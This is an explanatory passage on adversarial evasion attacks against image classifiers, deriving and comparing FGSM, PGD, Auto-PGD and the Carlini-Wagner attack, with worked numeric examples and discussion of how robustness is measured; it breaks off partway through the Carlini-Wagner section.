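# FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and ZOO attacks on image classifiers: how they work and why their ranking changes with the dataset and the model

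## What an evasion attack is and what counts as success

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "7", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer has adjusted using many labelled pictures. An evasion attack changes the picture to make the trained network return a wrong label, without altering the network itself. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original the perturbation. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training.

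Evasion attacks can make networks trained in the ordinary way misclassify almost every image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that labels 94.78% of small test photographs correctly, but 0% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

Four attacks have become standard for this kind of test: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), the Carlini-Wagner attack, and zeroth order optimization (ZOO). Which one is strongest depends on the dataset, the model, and what the experimenter counts as success.

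### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey picture has one brightness value per pixel and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Papers on attacks usually scale each value to run from 0 (fully off) to 1 (fully on), so an image with $d$ values is a point $x$ in $[0,1]^d$. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

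$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. If a photograph of a cat gets logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, which here is cat minus dog, or 2. The network misclassifies the image when the margin falls below zero, so an attacker has to reduce it by more than 2.

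Training uses a measure of how bad a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. For the cat, the loss is 0.13. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes training as a loop of two passes. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass uses the chain rule to compute how the loss would change with each of the network's parameters $\theta$. The training program then moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

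An attacker can run the same backward pass and continue it to the pixels. Training uses the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ to lower the loss by changing the parameters while the images stay fixed. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses $\nabla_x L$ to change the image so that the loss rises. This gradient has one entry for every value in the image, and a positive entry means that increasing that value slightly will raise the loss. A larger increase may not, because the gradient gives the slope only at the current image, and the slope may be different farther away.

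### Three datasets

Most published comparisons use the same three collections of images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the digits after quite large changes.

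CIFAR-10, made by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and aeroplanes. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values.

ImageNet is much larger, with full photographs in 1,000 classes. The number of values per image depends on the input size the network expects. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception-v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. Another common size, 224 by 224, gives 150,528.

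### How large a perturbation is

Write the perturbation as $\delta = x' - x$, where $x'$ is the altered image. Two measures of its size, or norms, dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, which combines changes across the whole image.

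The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two perturbations differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 each gives an L-infinity norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 by either measure. The one-value change is therefore smaller by L2 but about thirty times larger by L-infinity.

An attack's budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation it may use, measured in a stated norm. Budgets are often given as fractions of 255 because ordinary images store each value in 8 bits, which makes the smallest step they can record 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a sensible classifier should ignore any change smaller than that. The most common CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255 in L-infinity, lets an attack change each value by up to eight steps.

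Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no distance metric captures human perception perfectly, and they use the standard norms largely because earlier work did. A budget is a convention for comparing results rather than a measure of what a person sees.

### What the attacker wants and can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as "truck" for an image of a cat. Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker can build an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. The smallest untargeted perturbation for an image can therefore never be larger than the smallest targeted one.

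What the attacker can access matters as much as what the attacker wants to achieve. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters and so can compute gradients. This assumption favors the attacker, and NIST studies it because it shows how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary. Chen and colleagues object that most real systems keep their parameters private. They work in the score-based setting, where the attacker submits images and sees only the output scores. Each submission is a query, and queries are the main resource the attacker uses. In a stricter setting, the attacker sees only the final label.

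### Two problems, from two groups

A fixed-budget attack tries to do as much damage as it can within a given budget:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The subscript $p$ stands for the chosen norm, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. This formulation is still common. For example, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) uses it to test classifiers that read ballots.

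The attacker wants to change the label but maximises the loss instead, because the loss changes smoothly and gives a gradient to follow. A small change to one pixel almost always leaves the label the same, so the label's gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The loss is an imperfect substitute because it doesn't always determine whether the label is correct. With $K$ classes, a cross-entropy loss below $\log 2$ guarantees a correct label, since the true class then has more than half the probability, and a loss above $\log K$ guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, 0.69 and 2.30 for ten classes, the label can be right or wrong.

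A minimum-norm attack has no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta) \ne y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

A targeted attack must instead satisfy $\arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta) = t$, where $t$ is the class the attacker chose. The result is a distance for each image.

Let $d^*$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network on a given image. If attackers could solve both problems perfectly, the answers would agree, because a search within a budget $\epsilon$ would find an error exactly when $\epsilon$ is at least $d^*$. But the loss of a neural network has many separate peaks, and no practical method is guaranteed to find the highest. Different algorithms can therefore get different results, and their ranking can change from one network to another.

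Attacks on classifiers are older than both formulations. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could get past linear filters by disguising a few suspicious words and adding innocent ones. Lowd and Meek studied the same problem soon afterwards. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector.

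Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), who now included Šrndić and Laskov, replied the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, whose online copy carries a later date. They lowered the detector's "malicious" score by gradient descent, and whenever the altered sample exceeded a maximum distance from the original, they projected it back to the limit. They chose this fixed-budget problem because a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary fails as soon as the defender moves the threshold a little. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious PDF files past a linear detector almost every time. They also altered an MNIST 3 so that a classifier labelled it a 7.

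According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what deep networks learn, not how an attacker might fool them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to another class. They expected the object or its background to look different, but the changes were almost invisible. They coined the term "adversarial examples" and stated the minimum-norm problem in its targeted form.

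One of their MNIST comparisons shows that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size, which is why an attack has to be a search. Against a small network, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel, an L2 norm of about 1.8, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on only 4.3% of them.

Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as small as possible. They argue that minimal perturbations measure how sensitive a model is, while a security test should assume that the attacker uses everything the rules allow. Their argument is persuasive for judging whether a system is safe at a particular budget, but less so for comparing attacks, because somebody has to pick the budget and a result at one budget may not hold at another. Their remedy is the security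 evaluation curve, which plots accuracy as the budget increases.

Of the four standard attacks, FGSM and PGD work within a perturbation budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack and ZOO look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard many-step attack, though the 2013 procedure of descent and projection was already close to it. ZOO estimates gradients from queries to the model.

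| Attack | Access | Problem solved | Usual norm | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | Maximise the loss within a budget | L-infinity | One |
| PGD | White-box | Maximise the loss within a budget | L-infinity, sometimes L2 | Many |
| Carlini-Wagner | White-box | Minimise the perturbation that causes an error | L2, with an L-infinity version | Many |
| ZOO | Score-based | Minimise the perturbation that causes an error | L2 | Many, each on a few pixel values |

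### Counting successes

The success rate of an attack is the share of attacked images for which it reaches its goal under stated limits. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark covering more than 100 attack implementations, connect the two with a formula. If $d_x$ is the size of the perturbation that fooled the model on image $x$, and $N$ is the number of test images, then

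$$\text{success rate}(\epsilon) = \frac{\#\{x : d_x \le \epsilon\}}{N}, \qquad \text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = 1 - \text{success rate}(\epsilon)$$

An image that the model already misclassifies counts as a successful attack with a perturbation of size zero, so robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of zero equals ordinary accuracy.

Experimenters who attack only the images that the model classified correctly will report a different success rate. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images, and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those 900. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 55% by the benchmark's formula, but 50% if the experimenter counts only the 900 attacked images. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the denominator may think they describe two attacks of different strength.

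For minimum-norm attacks, papers more often report the mean or median perturbation size. The median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. Cinà and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with a success rate at a fixed budget, which is a different quantity. They also limit how much computation each attack may use. They count both forward and backward passes as queries, so a step that computes one gradient uses two queries.

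Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Attacks cannot measure this exactly, because that would mean trying every allowed perturbation. Experimenters instead run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may find errors on more images.

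Biggio and colleagues encountered this gap in their PDF experiments. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other detectors they tried, because the networks' scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the descent stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled each sample towards known legitimate files, the attack became much more likely to evade the same networks.

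## Attacks that follow the gradient: one step (FGSM) and many steps (PGD)

FGSM and PGD both treat the loss as a linear function of the pixel values, which it nearly is over a short enough distance. FGSM uses this approximation to take a single step as large as the whole perturbation budget, while PGD takes a much smaller step, computes a new gradient, and repeats.

### Deriving the single step

Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient of the loss at the original image. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

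$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $|\delta_i|$ at or below $\epsilon$. An L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ without regard to the others. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Where it is exactly zero the choice makes no difference, and the sign function returns zero. The whole perturbation is therefore

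$$\delta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This is the step that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method. Their formula leaves out the limits on valid pixel values, so an implementation also has to clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

The sign comes from the choice of norm. An L2 budget limits the combined change to all the values, and the same argument then gives $\delta = \epsilon \, g / \|g\|_2$. This is the rescaled gradient, so values with a larger gradient change more.

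### When one step is exact

In a linear model with two classes, the margin is $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where each entry of $w$ is the true class's weight for that pixel value minus the other class's weight. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \, w$$

The fraction is always positive, so the gradient has the signs of $-w$ at every possible image. FGSM subtracts $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and adds $\epsilon$ wherever it is negative, which gives

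$$m(x+\delta) = m(x) - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

No other perturbation within the budget can lower the margin more, because every pixel value already contributes as much as it can. Goodfellow and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, the standard two-class linear model.

Suppose a linear model gives an image's three values weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the margin is 0.3 and the budget is 0.1. No value is within 0.1 of black or white, so none needs clipping. FGSM lowers the first value, raises the second and lowers the third, each by 0.1. These changes reduce the margin by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, or 0.35 in total. The new margin is −0.05, so the label flips.

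Taking more steps would not improve the attack, because the gradient has the same signs at the new point. Another step would push each value further in the same direction, and clipping to the budget would return it to where it was. Several smaller steps would also end at the same point. The smallest budget with which any attack can succeed is 0.3 divided by 3.5, or about 0.086.

In the same example, the attack fails if the attacker follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Scaled so that its largest entry uses the full 0.1, the gradient gives changes of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, which lower the margin by only 0.2625. Under an L2 budget, the gradient is the better direction. A perturbation of Euclidean length $r$ lowers the margin by $2.29r$ along the gradient but only $2.02r$ along its sign.

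In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) criticize signed steps for discarding how strongly each pixel value affects the loss. In their ImageNet experiments, repeated signed steps needed more iterations than the alternatives when all the attacks added the same total amount of perturbation. The criticism is fair when the total matters, but an L-infinity budget limits only the largest change to any pixel value. Under that budget, a signed step increases the linear approximation of the loss the most.

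The formula also shows why small changes can do so much damage. If an image has $n$ values and the average size of a weight is $a$, the margin drops by $\epsilon a n$, so the drop grows with $n$ even though the budget stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255 give a drop of 0.96. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model that separated MNIST 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

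With three or more classes, FGSM is no longer exact even for a linear model. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines the weights of all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, but the attacker needs only one of them to overtake the true class. The best perturbation for getting a cat classified as a dog is seldom the best for getting it classified as a truck. For a linear model, the attacker can fix this by computing a separate signed step against each wrong class and keeping the one that leaves the lowest margin.

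### When one step overshoots

Goodfellow and colleagues built FGSM to test their hypothesis that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, and they took the success of such a crude attack as evidence. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off, which changes the network's slope. A larger budget lets more units switch during the step, so the gradient at the original image becomes a worse predictor of how the network behaves at the end of it.

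A single pixel is enough to show the problem. Suppose its value starts at 0, the attacker may raise it by any amount $d$ up to 1, and the margin is

$$m(d) = 0.2 - d + 0.9d^2$$

At $d = 0$ the slope of the margin is −1, so raising the pixel lowers the margin and raises the loss. FGSM uses the whole budget in one step and moves to $d = 1$, where the margin is 0.1. The label is still correct, so the attack fails. An attacker who takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the gradient after each one reaches a margin of 0.006 at $d = 0.25$ and −0.075 at $d = 0.5$, where the image is misclassified.

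Every value of $d$ between about 0.26 and 0.85 causes an error here, but FGSM jumps over the interval. With a budget of 0.5 it would have succeeded. A larger budget should never make an attack weaker, since the attacker doesn't have to use all of it. FGSM can get weaker because it always uses the full budget. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends checking that success rises with the budget and that attacks with many steps beat attacks with one. It also says that FGSM was never meant to be a strong attack and should not be the only one in a test.

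The overshoot matters less at small budgets. Mądry and colleagues observe that the loss is then often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

The obvious repair is to repeat FGSM with a smaller step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method, or BIM. It starts at the original image and applies

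$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big), \qquad x^0 = x$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and "clip" returns each value to the allowed range. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/255. For a budget of $k/255$ they took the smaller of $k+4$ and $1.25k$ steps, which makes 10 steps at 8/255 and 20 at 16/255. They chose this rule by trial, to let the perturbation reach the edge of the budget at a tolerable cost.

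PGD adds a random starting point, and usually several of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls the two methods nearly identical apart from that, and warns that running both adds little to a test. In full, PGD with an L-infinity budget works as follows:

1. Add a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each value of the original image, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
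2. Run the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient at the current image.
3. Add $\alpha$ to every value whose gradient is positive, and subtract $\alpha$ from every value whose gradient is negative.
4. Move any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to the edge of the budget.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
6. If the network now gives a wrong label, stop and report a success. Otherwise go back to line 2, until the allotted steps run out.
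7. Return to line 1 with new random numbers, until the allotted restarts run out.

Line 4 is the projection that gives the method its name. It replaces the current image with the nearest image within the budget. The L-infinity budget is a box around the original image, so clipping each value separately gives the nearest image. Suppose the original value is 5 on the 0–255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The budget allows values from −3 to 13. If the current value is 12 and the gradient is positive, the step gives 14, and the projection returns it to 13. If the current value is 1 and the gradient is negative, the step gives −1. This is within the budget, but pixel values can't go below 0, so line 5 raises it to 0.

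Under an L2 budget, the procedure is the same except for the step and the projection. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, write the step as $\alpha$ times the gradient divided by its length. If the perturbation $\delta$ is then longer than $\epsilon$, the projection multiplies it by $\epsilon / \|\delta\|_2$. Clipping pixels to the valid range afterwards cannot make the perturbation exceed the budget, because the original image is within that range and clipping only moves values towards it.

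For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss with the target class instead of the true class and subtracts the signed step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted attack there may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the original image, which for a dog might be an aeroplane.

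Line 6 is easy to get wrong because PGD can step into a region where the classifier makes errors and then out again, so a program that checks only the last image will miss some successful attacks. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the careful version, which tests every step of every restart and counts an image as robust only if none of them caused an error.

### Step size, step count and restarts

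FGSM's only setting is the perturbation budget. PGD has at least three more, and choosing them poorly can make a vulnerable model look robust.

A pixel value can move no further than the step size multiplied by the number of steps. In the one-pixel example, ten steps of 0.01 reach only $d = 0.1$, where the margin is still 0.109. With steps of 1, the pixel goes from 0 to 1, where the slope has the opposite sign, so the next step takes it back to 0. It then alternates between two correctly labelled images until the run ends. A run can therefore stall because its steps are too short or too long, and extra steps help only when they are too short.

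Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, so each pixel value can move at most 0.4 in total. From the original image, it can reach either edge of the allowed range, but a random start may put it at the wrong edge, 0.6 from the right one. On CIFAR-10, they trained against 7 steps of 2/255 and tested with 20. The allowed range there is 16/255 wide, so a value can cross it in 20 steps (40/255 of movement) but not in 7 (14/255).

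Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, searched over step sizes and step counts and found that the MNIST settings were much weaker than the best ones. One network was trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. Its accuracy was 70.6% against 40 steps of 0.01, 39.0% against 200 steps of about 0.2, and 5.0% when they repeated the longer attack from 10,000 random starts. An undefended network fell to 0% under the weakest of these attacks, so the settings matter most for models whose robustness is in doubt.

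A moderate step size usually works well. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* tried step sizes of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 with 20, 40 and 60 steps at a budget of 8/255. The middle size, about a third of the budget, did best at every step count. But the best fixed size differs from model to model, and smaller budgets generally need smaller steps.

How much restarts help depends on the shape of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far from one another as random points in the box, yet their final losses were almost the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. If they are right, a few restarts should be enough.

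Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 restarts for single MNIST images and found a different pattern on networks trained with a related method, clean logit pairing. For some images, only a good starting point led to a loss above $\log 10$, the level that guarantees an error with ten classes. The two findings are compatible because Mądry and colleagues studied ordinary and adversarially trained networks, while the logit methods produce loss surfaces with many separate peaks. Together, however, the findings limit the conjecture to networks with a well-behaved loss.

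Melis and colleagues found that switching random starts on or off typically changed the success rate by 0.1 percentage points or less on three recent adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) goes further and argues that random starts slow a test down. It also argues against giving every image the same number of steps, since some images are much harder to attack than others and extra steps on the hardest ones seldom help.

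The rule that turns gradients into steps can also affect how strong PGD is. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) compared plain PGD with a version that uses Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step for each pixel value separately. They tuned both attacks for each model. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, at a budget of 0.33, accuracy was 60.1% under plain PGD and 53.4% under the Adam version. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, accuracy was 57.1% under both attacks.

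*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests checking whether an attack has stalled by doubling the number of steps and confirming that the success rate doesn't rise. This test catches runs that were too short, but not a pixel that bounces between 0 and 1. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automated the diagnosis with six indicators computed from the attack's progress, each linked to a fix. They tried the indicators on more than 15 models and found two kinds of failure that nobody had described before, both affecting widely used attack code.

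### Which loss to climb

PGD can also stall because the gradient disappears. For a correctly labelled image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network gives the right answer a probability of almost 1, $1 - p_y$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. The attack can still use a very small gradient because it needs only the sign. But computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, and anything smaller than about $10^{-45}$ becomes exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the step doesn't change the image.

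If we multiply the network's last layer by 100, the logits for the earlier photograph go from 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck to 500, 300 and 0. The network still gives every image the same label, so it is exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of "dog" is now about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes zero too, so PGD with that loss can no longer move the image.

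Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in nearly every entry, and PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

One alternative is to climb the negative of the margin, which papers call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner:

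$$L_{CW} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

This loss leads directly towards an error and has no softmax that could round its gradient to zero. It does still grow and shrink with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. They proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which divides the margin by another gap between logits:

$$L_{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

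Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-0) = -0.4$, and multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong. This loss needs at least three classes.

In a targeted attack, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes at the end instead of the start, once the network is confident in the target. Ozbulak and colleagues show that when the network is confident in some other class, the gradient both lowers that class and raises the target, so the attack starts fast. By the time the gradient vanishes, the attack has succeeded, so this matters only to an attacker who wants the network to be even more confident in the wrong answer.

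### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein blamed the fixed step size for much of PGD's unreliability. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes, and the loss levelled off early in nearly every case. Only extremely small steps avoided this, but they did no better in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with very long steps and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the total number of steps, $N$. The first step size is $\eta = 2\epsilon$, enough to cross the whole box. Each update computes an ordinary PGD step and then blends it with the previous move:

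$$z^{k+1} = P\big(x^k + \eta \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = P\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

$P$ projects onto the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range. The last term is momentum, which adds a quarter of the previous move to the next one and damps the oscillation that long steps cause.

At certain checkpoints the program decides whether to halve the step size. With $N = 100$ they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps start long, to leave time for exploring the box, and shrink to 6% of the total. The program halves the step if either of two things has happened since the last checkpoint:

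- Fewer than 75% of the steps raised the loss.
- The best loss found so far did not improve, and the program had not already halved the step at the previous checkpoint.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best image found so far instead of the current one, because short steps are useful only near a promising point.

The one-pixel example shows the effect of momentum. Auto-PGD starts at $d = 0$ with a step size of 2, and the projection stops the first step at $d = 1$. The gradient now points back, and an ordinary step would end at 0. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way there, to 0.25, then adds a quarter of its previous move, which was 1, and reaches $d = 0.5$. The margin there is −0.075, so the attack succeeds on its second step. Plain PGD with the same step size would keep alternating between 0 and 1.

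Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models built to resist L-infinity perturbations. The six versions used step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss. The table gives the average robust accuracy over all 43 models for Auto-PGD and for the version of PGD that most often did best. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

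| Loss | PGD with momentum, step $\epsilon/4$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Auto-PGD's step rule lowers accuracy by a further one or two points on average, while replacing the cross-entropy loss lowers it by four or five. The effect of the loss varies widely between models. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD left 44.75% accuracy with cross-entropy and 44.28% with a targeted form of DLR. On another model, it left 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with targeted DLR. The choice of loss made little difference for models built to resist L2 perturbations.

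Plain PGD beat Auto-PGD mostly on models where the best fixed step was as large as $2\epsilon$. Croce and Hein suspect that these models' gradients are of little use, and that PGD with such long steps amounts to a random search with some guidance. Auto-PGD shortens its steps to search locally with more care, which doesn't help on these models.

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) keeps Auto-PGD's step-size rule, including the checkpoints and both conditions, but changes the direction of each step by mixing the new gradient with earlier search directions. Croce and Hein made Auto-PGD the core of AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. It runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, then Auto-PGD with targeted DLR against nine wrong classes, then a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and finally Square Attack, a random search that uses only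 the model's scores.

### What each attack costs

FGSM needs one gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass. This is little enough compute that Goodfellow and colleagues could use it throughout training. BIM and PGD need one gradient per step, and PGD repeats its steps for each restart. Auto-PGD uses the same compute per step as PGD, since its checkpoints only reuse losses it has already computed. Each forward pass also shows whether the previous step succeeded, so checking for success adds only one forward pass, after the last step.

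| Attack | Gradients per image | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 2 |
| BIM at a budget of 8/255 | 10 | 20 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 40 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 80 |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 200 |

These are upper limits, because an attack can stop as soon as it succeeds. The strongest attack that Mosbach and colleagues ran on MNIST used 200 steps and 10,000 restarts, so it could need up to two million gradients for one image. Restarts can run in parallel on suitable hardware, but the steps within each run must be done in order.

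Melis and colleagues counted the passes that AutoAttack used on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On the three adversarially trained models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy took 186 to 200 passes per image on average. Adding the targeted version brought the total to between about 1,260 and 1,720 and typically raised the success rate by one to three percentage points. The full sequence took about 5,700 to 8,100 passes, and the last two attacks added almost no successes. On a fourth model, whose defence hides its gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate by about ten points.

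## Searching for the smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD require a perturbation budget set in advance, so finding the smallest perturbation that fools a network would mean running them repeatedly at different budgets. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead includes the perturbation's size in the quantity it minimises.

The requirement that the label be wrong is harder to enforce than a budget. A program can enforce a budget by moving the image back to the nearest point within it, but no simple projection leads to the nearest image the network gets wrong, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Szegedy and colleagues had therefore replaced the requirement with a penalty, a term that is large while the label is still correct. Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty and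 reworked the rest of the method.

### The objective and its weight

For a target class $t$, the L2 version of the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\big)$$

The first term is the squared length of the perturbation, and the constant $c$ weights the second. With $\kappa = 0$, the usual setting, $f$ is how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit is the highest. A function that falls to zero and then stays flat is called a hinge. For the cat with logits of 5, 3 and 0, $f$ is 2 if the target is "dog" and 5 if it is "truck". In an untargeted attack, $f$ uses the margin instead, which is also 2 here.

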